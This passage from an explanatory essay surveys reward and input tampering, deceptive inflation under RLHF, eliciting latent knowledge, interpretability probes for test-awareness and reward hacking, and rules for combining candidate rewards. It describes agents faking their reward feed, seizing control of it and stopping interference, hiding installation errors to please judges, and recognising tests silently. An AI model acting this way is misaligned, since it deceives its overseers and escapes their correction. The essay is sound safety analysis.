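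That remedy doesn't help with R2, because an agent that pursues R2 can fake the feed without changing its reward function. To prevent input tampering, Everitt and colleagues recommend a more general form of Hibbard's idea, in which the reward function takes as its input the agent's *belief state*, a summary of what the agent's history implies about the world. The agent then uses its observations only to keep those beliefs accurate.

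With a belief-based reward, an agent can also tamper with the model that produces its beliefs. One model might represent 90% confidence that a woman is happy as (0.9, 0.1), and a later one might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old order would then reward the agent for making her unhappy. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its future models if it plans as though its present one will stay in use. The result assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

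Even then, the reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly, and the observations must sometimes reveal whether the task has succeeded. Training a model to predict observations does not require it to represent a difference that never affects them. If a woman's real and pretended happiness always led to the same observations, the agent's beliefs might not distinguish them, in which case no reward function over those beliefs could either.

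Everitt and colleagues point out that if the reward function has its own camera, the agent can fake that camera's feed and still see through the other one. An agent that plans with the same camera that determines its reward loses useful information when it covers the lens.

### An agent that tests where its reward comes from

The agents so far have known which reward they were pursuing, but an agent in training might not. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter warned in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain power so that it can intervene in its own reward. In 2022, Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne developed the argument for an agent that is unsure where its reward comes from. Cohen explained it in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

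He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera films the number, and a computer passes it to an agent as reward. After some time, the agent can explain its rewards in two ways. On the *distal model*, the reward equals the number on the box. On the *proximal model*, it equals the number that reaches the camera. Both models fit the past rewards perfectly, just as R1 and R2 can both fit a set of accurate clips.

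The agent could find out which model is right by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, because the signal passes through the camera, so the agent will discard the distal model. From then on, its best plan is to control what reaches the camera and to stop anyone from interfering.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how likely it is that the reward follows the feed and on how far ahead the agent looks. In the earlier example, honest work earns 0.8 under either reading, while a fake feed earns 1 if the reward follows the feed and 0.1 if it follows the people. Suppose that trying the fake feed once would settle the question. If the two readings are equally likely, the trial earns 0.55 on average, which is 0.25 less than honest work. It also has a 50% chance of revealing a way to earn an extra 0.2 on every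 later step, so the test raises the expected total reward if at least three steps remain after it. If the probability of the feed reading is 1 in 1,000, about 3,500 steps must remain, and if it is one in a billion, about 3.5 billion.

Cohen lists six assumptions and discusses where most of them might fail:

| Assumption | Possible exception |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | A narrow system that does one job well without reasoning about its goal |
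| It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises the value of information | An agent that someone deliberately designs to plan differently, as Cohen has done |
| It doesn't start out finding the distal model far more plausible | A chess program, for which "winning earns reward" is much simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
| Experiments are cheap | A short-sighted agent, for which one experiment takes up much of the time it cares about |
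| Some available course of action would give it secure control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, whose rewards end before the operator leaves |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents in a game that it is possible to win | None; Cohen thinks this is fairly clear |

Much of the argument that the agent would run a test depends on the assumption about plausibility. If the agent initially favored the distal model strongly enough, it would never run the test. Armstrong ranks the R1 reading only slightly behind R2, which would easily satisfy this assumption. The argument depends almost as much on a long planning horizon, as the arithmetic shows. The last two assumptions are needed only for the more alarming conclusion that the agent would take control from people. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced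 reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

One interviewer suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the proximal model could accommodate this. If the developers press a button to cancel a reward, the agent can conclude that reward equals whatever reaches the camera while nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated, and he thought researchers should investigate whether enough such complications could make the proximal model implausible.

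The argument also requires the agent to keep receiving rewards while it acts. A learner that inferred its reward from a fixed set of clips, and received no more labels, could hold up a fake video without learning which interpretation of the reward was right. Cohen expects agents that see no reward after deployment to be of limited use in some settings, because they can't find out when they have misunderstood the goal.

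### Does training produce a reward maximiser?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner objects to a premise behind many of these arguments. He defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably prefers reward to the completed task when it can have only one. He argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce such an agent, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it.

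Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the robot's habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up. Later, the robot may realise it could press the button itself. According to Turner, it would have no particular motive to do so, because thoughts about pressing the button have never earned it a reward. It might even avoid the button if it foresaw that pressing it would change its habits and leave rubbish on the floor. Hibbard's proof about self-modification uses similar reasoning.

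Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, since it is defined as a reward maximiser, but he doubts that real training leads to anything like AIXI. Ring and Orseau's arguments therefore still hold for agents that maximise a function of their observations, but they are weak evidence about what a trained network will do. The conclusions of Hibbard and of Everitt and colleagues also describe what follows from a given objective, without establishing whether training can produce an agent with that objective.

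The objection doesn't rule out R2 either, because an agent could come to value happy-looking videos for their own sake without caring about its reward signal. Turner points out that selecting agents for high reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training. In Armstrong's example, both happy people and happy videos always accompany reward. Turner's argument therefore gives some reason to doubt that the agent will hack its reward counter, but no reason to expect that it will care about the people.

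Cohen's argument is more open to challenge because it depends on an agent that treats reward as the thing to maximise. He gave two replies on the podcast Hear This Idea. The first is that an agent that has to master a series of unfamiliar video games must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing, and it can interfere with that observation whether or not anyone calls it "reward". The second is that he finds it implausible that an agent could become far better than any person at maximising reward without trying to. He sees little real disagreement with Turner about narrow systems. Turner might say that a chess program just wants to win, while Cohen would say that it firmly believes reward comes from winning.

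Evolution is a possible counterexample to Cohen's second reply. It selected humans for reproductive success, yet most people don't make that their goal. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and selects only on the basis of lives people have lived, whereas a training algorithm with a world model could test a policy in imagined situations, including ones where an old habit no longer brings reward. This is a reasonable prediction about future algorithms, but it doesn't show that current ones produce reward maximisers.

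Cohen's first reply seems stronger. It applies to any agent that must keep learning its goal from a signal after deployment, and his argument is most convincing for such agents. Turner wrote in a note added in 2023 that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly rather than having it plan with a world model. He has since conceded that language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

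A proof that tampering is not optimal doesn't guarantee that a trained agent will avoid it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, received a signal for relieving their own needs. The total they could earn from this signal was capped, and solving the task was the optimal policy at every setting the researchers checked. Yet in both tasks, the agents relieved their needs and ended the episode without solving the task. They went back to the task when the researchers added a modest penalty for resetting the signal.

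## When the people giving feedback also see only a feed

The people who label Armstrong's clips see only the videos, as the AI does, so their labels record what they believe about the people on film. This is *partial observability*, in which an agent or a human judge sees only part of what happened. More careful labellers can detect a fake smile only if the video contains some sign that it is fake.

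The same problem can arise when developers train chatbots and software assistants with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two examples of an AI's behaviour, a program infers a reward function from their choices, and further training adjusts the AI to earn more of that reward. These people often see only a log or a final answer, not the work behind it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF learns from them when that happens.

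### What a judge's choices reveal

Suppose first that the judge sees everything. Let *s* be a whole sequence of states, *s*₀ to *s*_T. The true reward function R gives each state a value, and the *return* G adds up those values over the sequence:

G(*s*) = Σₜ γᵗ R(*s*ₜ)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later states. Every return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the same matrix Γ turns any reward function R into its return function, G = ΓR.

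People sometimes pick the worse of two options, so the model makes their choices probabilistic. The judge prefers *s* to *s′* with probability

σ(β(G(*s*) − G(*s′*))), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Two sequences with equal returns each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a larger β makes the judge more consistent. With enough comparisons, a learner can work out the difference in return between any two sequences from how often the judge chooses each one. It can then reconstruct G, except for a constant added to every return, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

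A judge who sees only a sequence of observations *o* has to guess at the states. Let B(*s* | *o*) be the probability she gives to *s* after watching *o*. These probabilities form the *belief matrix* B, with a row for each possible recording and a column for each sequence of states. Multiplying B by G gives the return she expects from each recording:

(BG)(*o*) = Σₛ B(*s* | *o*) G(*s*)

She now compares these expected returns instead of the true ones. Her beliefs can be quite wrong, since the model's only constraint on B is that each row adds up to 1.

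Standard RLHF ignores this step and treats her choices as though she had seen the states. If each sequence *s* always produces the same recording O(*s*), the learner ends up with

G_obs(*s*) = (BG)(O(*s*))

G_obs is a feed reward because it gives the same value to any two sequences that look the same on the recording. The judge's own reward is R1, since she cares about the people and not the pixels. The learning procedure therefore leads to the feed reading even if that reading isn't the simpler one. Lang and colleagues note one exception, which they consider unrealistic. If the judge knew exactly how the AI tends to behave and reasoned perfectly about it, the AI's average score would be correct even though she misjudged individual recordings.

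### Hidden errors and needless logs

The main example is an AI assistant that has installed a graphics driver and now has to install CUDA, a package of software for graphics chips. The judge sees only a log. The assistant can skip CUDA, try to install it normally, or try with an extra instruction that discards error messages. A successful installation produces the same log with or without that instruction. A blank log could mean that the assistant skipped CUDA or that the installation failed and the assistant hid the errors.

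To see how this goes wrong, suppose a successful installation is worth 6, skipping it is worth 0, a failure with visible errors is worth −4, and a failure with hidden errors is worth −6, because the user will waste time finding out what happened. Half of all attempts succeed. When the judge sees a blank log, she thinks there is a 25% chance that the assistant hid a failure, so she values the log at 0.25 × (−6) = −1.5.

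| The assistant's choice | True average return | Average return as the judge sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 0 | −1.5 |
| Install normally | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.25 |

RLHF would teach the assistant to hide errors, even though installing normally is better. A more suspicious judge would prevent this. If she believed that more than two-thirds of blank logs came from hidden failures, she would value a blank log below −4 and prefer a visible error message.

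Lang and colleagues measure such mistakes with two quantities. The *overestimation error* of a sequence is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each is zero if there is no excess. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than a reference policy and also looks better to the judge. This definition doesn't require the assistant to intend anything. In the example, hiding errors meets both conditions, since it raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 2.25 and the apparent return from 1 to 2.25.

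The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which a policy reduces the judge's underestimation error but lowers the true return. Suppose an assistant is asked to install the Python library NumPy, and the installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The assistant can turn on detailed logging to prove that it did the work, but this produces pages of text the user doesn't want. If the judge suspects that a blank log means the assistant did nothing, RLHF trains it to produce the detailed log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an hour-long meeting recounting last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

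A judge can also be too trusting in the same task. If they are confident that a blank log means a silent success, they will give an assistant that skips installing NumPy the same rating as one that installs it. An honest attempt may fail and print an error, so skipping the installation can look like the better policy.

Lang and colleagues proved that these two faults cover every case of a certain kind. Take a policy that is optimal according to RLHF but not in truth, and compare it with one that is optimal in truth but not according to RLHF. If each sequence of states produces a fixed recording, the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. For any policy,

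apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

where each term is an average. The RLHF policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the other policy. Its overestimation must therefore be higher or its underestimation lower, and these are the remaining conditions for the two faults.

In small simulations, the assistant switched from hiding errors to installing normally exactly where the theory predicted. The NumPy results matched the theory in all but four settings. These simulations check the mathematics with an artificial judge, so they can't show how often real judges cause this behaviour. Lang and colleagues call their model of human choice optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in the model. They also assume that the AI's actions affect the recording only through the state of the world, which excludes the case where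 an AI writes its own progress report.

### What stays ambiguous when the beliefs are known

An obvious repair is to stop pretending that the judge saw everything. If the learner knows B, it can look for return functions that explain her choices given what she believed. How much this helps depends on two sets:

- The *kernel* of B, written ker B, contains every change to the return function that leaves the expected return of every recording the same. The judge's choices can't reveal such a change.
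- The *image* of Γ, written im Γ, contains every return function that some reward function over states can produce.

The theorem says that a return function G̃ predicts exactly the same choices as the true G if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + *c*, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

for some constant *c*. Lang and colleagues call the overlap ker B ∩ im Γ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the choices determine the return function up to the harmless constant. Otherwise, no amount of further feedback of the same kind will settle the matter.

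Armstrong's clips are a simple case in which the ambiguity remains. The person on film may be happy, pretending or visibly sad, and the judge takes any smile to be genuine with probability 0.9. If happiness is worth 1 and the other states 0, a smile is worth 0.9 to the judge. But a smile would also be worth 0.9 if pretending were worth 9 and the other states 0. Both reward functions predict every choice the judge will make, but an agent that adopted the second would get unhappy people to smile on film.

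The ambiguity can also vanish even when the judge can't tell two histories apart. Suppose a recording shows that a woman had one happy day and one sad day, but not which came first. The judge can't reveal a preference between the two orders. But if a happy day is worth the same whenever it comes, no reward function can favour either order, so the learner loses nothing. In the formula, the difference between the two orders belongs to ker B but not to im Γ.

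The two installation tasks differ in the same way. In the CUDA task, a log that reports success doesn't show whether the assistant suppressed error messages. The judge's choices determine only an average of the values of the two outcomes, so a reward function that gives an enormous value to success with suppressed errors could still fit those choices. In the NumPy task, a blank log can mean either that the installation succeeded silently or that the assistant never attempted it. But no reward function over individual states can produce the only change to the returns that the judge would miss, so the ambiguity disappears.

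Lang and colleagues tested a standard learner and a learner given B on four versions of these tasks. The standard learner chose the wrong policy every time. The learner given B chose the best policy in both NumPy versions and one CUDA version, but in the other CUDA version it still chose a policy that hid errors. Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the one CUDA version to luck, because the ambiguity remained there.

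In practice nobody will know B exactly. When the ambiguity is zero, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. Otherwise, the learner needs another assumption to choose among the reward functions that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion about distinguishing people's preferences from their errors.

### Beliefs about features

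A judge who reads a log thinks about whether the program works and whether the assistant was honest, rather than assigning probabilities to complete histories of the world. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes her beliefs in terms of *features*, properties that a sequence can have to some degree. The vector λ(ξ) gives the true strength of each feature in a sequence ξ, and ε(*o*) gives the strength she believes each feature has after seeing *o*. Her reward attaches a value to each feature. The true return is the sum of these values weighted by λ(ξ), and her feedback is the same sum weighted by ε(*o*).

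Some people who watched a simulated robot hand on video rewarded it when it only seemed to grasp a ball. If the learner accounts for their belief that the hand had grasped the ball, it can attribute their approval to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball.

Lang and Forré's belief model is *complete* when the ambiguity vanishes. It is guaranteed to be complete if one can build every true feature vector λ(ξ) by adding and subtracting multiples of the belief vectors ε(*o*). The belief matrix B is a special case of their framework, so the model is complete for the NumPy task and incomplete for the CUDA task.

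The condition asks for variety in the judge's beliefs more than for accuracy. Let the two features be real happiness and acted happiness. If every smile gives the judge the belief vector (0.9, 0.1), her feedback supplies one equation for two unknown values. Now add clips filmed after the actors think the camera is off, which give her the vector (0.2, 0.8). Suppose she scores the two kinds of clip 0.9 and 0.2. Then

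0.9*a* + 0.1*b* = 0.9 and 0.2*a* + 0.8*b* = 0.2

and the only solution is *a* = 1 for real happiness and *b* = 0 for acting. The learner recovers R1 from a judge who was never certain about a single clip. The result depends on knowing her belief vectors, which is a lot to ask when nobody has a list of the features people use.

Lang and Forré therefore show that a learner can use a substitute belief model that *covers* the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true model allows. If the substitute is complete, it gives the right return function. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, hoping that a linear formula can translate those representations into human features. This preliminary proposal, made in a theoretical paper, replaces the question of what the judge believes with questions about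 what an AI represents and how people could read it.

### The vault and its reporter

An AI that knows more than its judge could tell her what the recording leaves out, if we could train it to answer truthfully. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, sets out this training problem using an imagined building called the SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery guard a diamond. An AI runs the machinery using a *predictor*, which takes the video so far and a possible plan, and outputs the video the camera would show if the AI carried out that plan. People rate predicted videos, a program learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI looks for plans whose predicted videos would get a high rating.

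Many of the plans are too complicated for a person to follow, so people have to judge them by the video. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera can score as well as a plan that stops the thief. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on having more sensors than a capable AI can fool.

To predict that the camera will show a picture of a diamond, the predictor must account for the picture somewhere in its calculations. In this sense the AI has *latent knowledge* of the theft. Developers could add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on simple scenes where people are sure of the answer and hope it also answers truthfully in harder ones.

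At least two reporters would do perfectly in this training:

- The *direct translator* finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's calculations and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video and the plan, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

In the training scenes, a person would reach the true conclusion, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers. When a picture hides a theft, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. The two correspond closely to R1 and R2, except that they answer a question about the world instead of assigning a reward. As with R2, even a few false labels would favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues set that difficulty aside because they think the problem is hard enough with perfect labels.

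*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* tests proposals through a game. A "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker" looks for a plausible world in which that training produces the human simulator. One such world is enough to reject the proposal, even if it is unlikely, because the goal is a method that keeps working however capable AI becomes. A proposal that loses this game might still work on real systems.

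### Two ways to train the reporter

One proposal is to have the labels written by a trusted person who knows the truth because they operate the vault, and who tries to fool an observer. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits weakness 9, but the observer thinks only of weaknesses 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives the wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

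The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. It gets every label right that the direct translator does. But a powerful AI might tamper with the camera by using a fact about transistors that no human knows. Even the most thorough human observer would miss that, so the reporter would answer that the diamond was safe. AI tutors could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues worry that training might give the predictor some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than any tutor could teach them to people.

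Another proposal is to penalise complexity, much as a simplicity prior does. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people understand the world, including how their concepts relate, whereas a direct translator only has to specify where each concept is in the predictor. If the translator has the shorter description, the penalty should select it.

This fails if the predictor represents the world very differently from the way we do. The direct translator gets longer as the predictor's model moves further from the human one, but the human simulator doesn't, because its length depends on the human model. Suppose the reporter has to count the people in a room. Translation is easy if the predictor represents solid objects, harder if it represents molecules, and harder still if it represents atoms or fields. At some point the human simulator, which imitates a person watching the video, becomes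 shorter than the translator. Christiano and colleagues admit that this series of models isn't very realistic and couldn't continue forever, but they think translation may already be complicated for existing networks.

Carlsmith estimates that a pointer to an existing concept needs about 50 bits, so the direct translator can be very short if the predictor already has a variable for the diamond. But the human simulator can be shorter too, because a predictor that has learned a lot about people probably has a variable for what a viewer will believe. Simplicity therefore doesn't clearly favor either one, for much the same reason that it didn't separate happy people from happy-looking pixels.

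Christiano and colleagues found a penalty on computing time more promising, because a human simulator has to work through a person's inferences from the video, while a direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. They could describe worlds in which this advantage disappears, but they couldn't rule out that some set of training questions would preserve it. In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year, but in 2024 Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved.

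### Reading internal states in late 2026

Much of the argument depends on how real networks represent the world, which researchers can now examine directly. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers called *activations* before it produces more words. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, compares activations to brain activity, which is also hard to decode.

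Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a passage of English, and the other reconstructs the activation from that passage alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

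The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the decoded text showed the model recognizing a test more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations. In most of them, the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned it. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the decoded text showed this recognition on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark.

Unlike the reporter in the vault, the translator has no human mistakes to imitate, because nobody labels the activations it is trained on. But training rewards a passage for allowing a good reconstruction, whether or not the passage is true. As *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* points out, the passages can contain false claims, and they depend on which layer of the network one reads. In the vault case, the predictor may also represent both where the diamond is and what the viewer will believe. An accurate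 description of its activations could mention either, so a reader would have to know which of the two it described.

Other tools look for a particular kind of thought. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies *reward hacking*, in which a model gets its reward by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect this signal as the model works. A probe normally learns from labelled examples, so someone has to recognise reward hacking first. The probe may not react to a trick that no labeller could recognise, just as a reporter trained on easy scenes may not be truthful in hard ones.

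In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried to do without labels by picking out individual neurons in openly available models. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model.

If networks use concepts that people share, the direct translator could be fairly simple. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons are legible even in models with trillions of parameters, and that researchers had misread the classic evidence against this. A preliminary audit of one language model, Qwen3-32B, found that roughly 90% of neuron "poles", as the audit defined them, had one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, judged the work important but the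 excitement about it excessive. If the finding holds up, it weakens the breaker's case against a complexity penalty, because that case depends on the predictor having alien concepts. The translator would still have to be found, since a woman's mood or a diamond's location may depend on thousands of legible neurons at once.

Researchers have meanwhile become less ambitious about explaining models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving particular problems. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team there had mainly aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by breaking the network into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. It now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months,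 and concentrates on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.

Lindsey also argues that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring tools that inspect a model's activations directly, because judges who rely on what a model writes now see less of what it does. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

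*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that training models by rewarding them when their decoded activations look harmless would encourage them to satisfy the reader and make the method less useful for audits. The decoded text would then be one more feed, and a model could earn its reward by changing how its activations read without changing its behaviour.

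## Acting while both readings remain possible

The agent still has to act even if neither the labels nor the people who gave them can settle whether R1 or R2 is the right reward. Armstrong proposes that it generate both candidates and pursue both, with diminishing returns on each, so that every extra happy person or happy video adds less than the one before. The agent would make many videos that nobody needs, but Armstrong accepts this waste because the agent would also help people.

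Generating the candidate rewards is difficult, and a set of image tests called HappyFaces was designed to study that step. If the agent manages it, how much it does for people depends heavily on how it combines the two rewards.

### Dividing 100 units of effort

Imagine an agent with 100 units of effort that spends *x* of them on people and the rest on videos. Fake videos are cheap, so a unit spent on videos yields 1,000 times the reward of a unit spent on people:

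R1 = *x* and R2 = 1,000(100 − *x*)

The agent thinks the two readings are equally likely, so it gives each a weight of 1/2. If it adds the weighted rewards, a unit of effort is worth 500 when spent on videos and 0.5 when spent on people, so the agent spends all its effort on videos.

Now let the agent add the square roots of the rewards. At the best split, a little more effort has to be worth the same on either side, which means

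1/√*x* = √1,000/√(100 − *x*)

This gives 100 − *x* = 1,000*x*, so people get about 0.1 units, which is hardly better than nothing even though square roots have diminishing returns.

Logarithms work much better. The logarithm of R2 is log 1,000 + log(100 − *x*), and the first term is the same however the agent divides its effort. How easy videos are to make therefore does not affect the decision, and people get 50 units.

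Giving R1 equal weight is generous, however. Wentworth had objected that its weight would be exponentially small. Suppose it is 2^−30, about one in a billion, or a 30-bit lead for R2. (In the earlier example with 1,000 clips, R1 lost 141 bits from false labels alone.) With logarithms, each reward's share of the effort equals its weight, so people now get about 0.00000009 units. They get anything only because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If the agent instead uses log(1 + R), which is 0 when R is 0, they get nothing.

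| How the agent combines the rewards | Effort on people, equal weights | Effort on people, human reward weighted 2^−30 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum of square roots | 0.1 | Less than 10^−19 |
| Weighted sum of logarithms | 50 | 0.00000009 |
| Minimum, original scales | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Minimum, both rewards scaled from 0 to 1 | 50 | 50 |

One of Armstrong's examples has the same weakness. A robot earns a point for each turn it spends on one of two squares, left or right, but it is uncertain which one. If it assigns even slightly more probability to the left square, it goes there and stays forever. Armstrong then makes the reward for the *n*th turn on a square shrink in proportion to 1/(log *n* + 1). He shows that the robot will then keep returning to both squares, however unlikely one of them is to be the rewarded square. But if the robot gives the right square a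 probability of 2^−30, it will first spend so many turns on the left that the number has hundreds of millions of digits.

### What a minimum needs

In the last two rows of the table, the agent follows a different rule and tries only to raise whichever reward is lower. It ignores the weights, so R1 gets the same share whether the agent thinks it is likely or nearly impossible.

The result depends heavily on the scales, though. On the original scales, the agent spends 99.9 units on people, because a tiny effort on videos is enough to keep R2 level with R1. This split is an accident of the units. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change what an agent that maximises it would do, but multiplying R1 by a million would make this agent spend 99.9 units on videos. A sensible version has to put the rewards on a common scale first, for instance by setting the best achievable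 value of each to 1.

Taking the minimum also requires a good list of candidate rewards. Every reward on the list counts, so if 2^30 of them competed for effort on equal terms, people would be back to 0.00000009 units. A single bad candidate can also do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner can't easily rule out the reverse of a person's preferences. If the list contains both R1 and its reverse, scaled as 1 − R1, the minimum is highest when R1 is 1/2, so the agent has a reason to keep people half as happy as it could make them.

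In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong argues that anyone who uses a minimum needs a good reason to think it will work. If they have one, they can build it into a weighted average, which also lets the agent trade the benefit off against others. His earlier post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* made a similar case about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to become a worse guide to what we want once something optimises it. He wrote that ordinary expected utility can handle this as long as it includes all our uncertainty and knowledge. A reply, *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, argues that it doesn't handle the problem completely.

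Armstrong's argument has some force in the video example. The designers know that they didn't set out to produce fake videos, and a weight of 2^−30 on R1 doesn't reflect this. If they could tell the agent, the weight would rise and logarithms would again give people a decent share. But to do so, they would need a way to pick out R1 from the other candidates, which was the original difficulty.

### Two objections

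Jacob Cannell objected to Armstrong's proposal by citing *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomical payoff in return for your wallet. An agent that multiplies payoffs by probabilities hands over the wallet, because the stranger can always name a payoff large enough to outweigh any doubt.

If an agent considers many possible rewards, one of them could resemble the mugger's offer, with a tiny probability and an enormous payoff. If the effort example had a third candidate with a weight of only 2^−30 but a reward of 10^12 for each unit of effort, its weighted value would be about 931 per unit, against 500 for videos. An agent maximizing the weighted sum would then devote all its effort to the third candidate. Using logarithms would reduce that candidate's share to about 0.00000009 units, but would give R1 just as little if its weight were as low. Using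 the minimum would protect R1 at any weight, but with all three rewards on a common scale, it would also give the third candidate a third of the effort. No rule based on weights and payoffs alone can protect an unlikely R1 and also ignore an equally unlikely absurd candidate, so the agent needs some other reason to treat them differently.

Gordon Worley argued that the proposal sidesteps the problem of grounding, which seems to describe it accurately. An agent can use diminishing returns to divide its effort among the candidates it already has, but this can't make any of those candidates refer to people. If every candidate is a form of R2, a careful compromise among them might not help anyone. But Armstrong doesn't need the agent to know which candidate is correctly grounded, only that one of them is. An agent with a detailed model of people might well meet this weaker requirement.

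### Noticing that the rewards have come apart

An agent could also try to find out when the choice between its candidates starts to matter. In *Reward splintering for AI design* (2021), Armstrong treats happiness as a bundle of features that usually occur together, including a feeling, a smile, certain brain chemicals and a tendency to say "I am happy" in surveys. *Reward splintering* happens when features that occurred together in training, and so defined a single reward, stop occurring together in new situations.

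His example is an AI that talks to people, who then click to say whether they were happy with the conversation. A happy click earns a reward of 1 and a disappointed click earns 0. Later the AI learns to detect smiles and finds that they match the clicks almost perfectly. It can now interpret its reward as depending on clicks or on smiles, but it would act the same way under either interpretation. The reward splinters only when the AI meets smiling people who leave without clicking, or bored people who click at random.

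Sometimes the agent itself breaks the connection between the video feed and the people behind it, for example by faking the video. Armstrong imagines a similar case, in which an AI that enforces the law becomes powerful enough to change it. He wants an AI to be especially cautious in such cases.

To detect splintering, the AI gives each candidate reward *r* a score

*f*(*r*) = exp(−*d*(*r*) − *c*(*r*))

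where *d*(*r*) measures how far the candidate departs from the labels and *c*(*r*) is its complexity. Let *m*(*r*) be the most reward the AI could expect from *r* if it pursued nothing else. The amount of splintering is then

Σ *f*(*r*) *m*(*r*) − *m*(Σ *f*(*r*) *r*)

The first term is what the AI could achieve if it could serve each candidate separately. The second is the best it can do with a single course of action for the weighted mixture. When the difference passes some threshold, the AI can conclude that its candidates have come into serious conflict.

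As long as an agent can film only real people, making them happy satisfies both R1 and R2, so the difference is zero. In the effort example, both rewards are scaled from 0 to 1 and each has a weight of 1/2. The first term is then 1 and the second is 1/2, so half the possible value is lost.

On the original scales, however, the two terms are 50,050 and 50,000. A loss of 0.1% would probably not exceed any threshold, even though people are getting nothing. If R1 has a weight of 2^−30, the loss is only about one part in a billion even on a common scale. The measure therefore works when R1 has substantial weight, but is least likely to detect a problem when the agent is about to ignore R1.

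Once the AI has noticed the conflict, Armstrong suggests two responses. The first is conservatism. He proposes starting with something deliberately over-cautious, such as a *smooth minimum*, and letting the AI adopt a more tailored rule as it learns what people care about. A smooth minimum stays close to the lowest reward without ignoring the others completely. One common version is

−(1/*k*) log Σ exp(−*k* *r*ᵢ)

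With *k* = 10 and rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, a small gain in the lower reward counts about 400 times as much as the same gain in the higher one.

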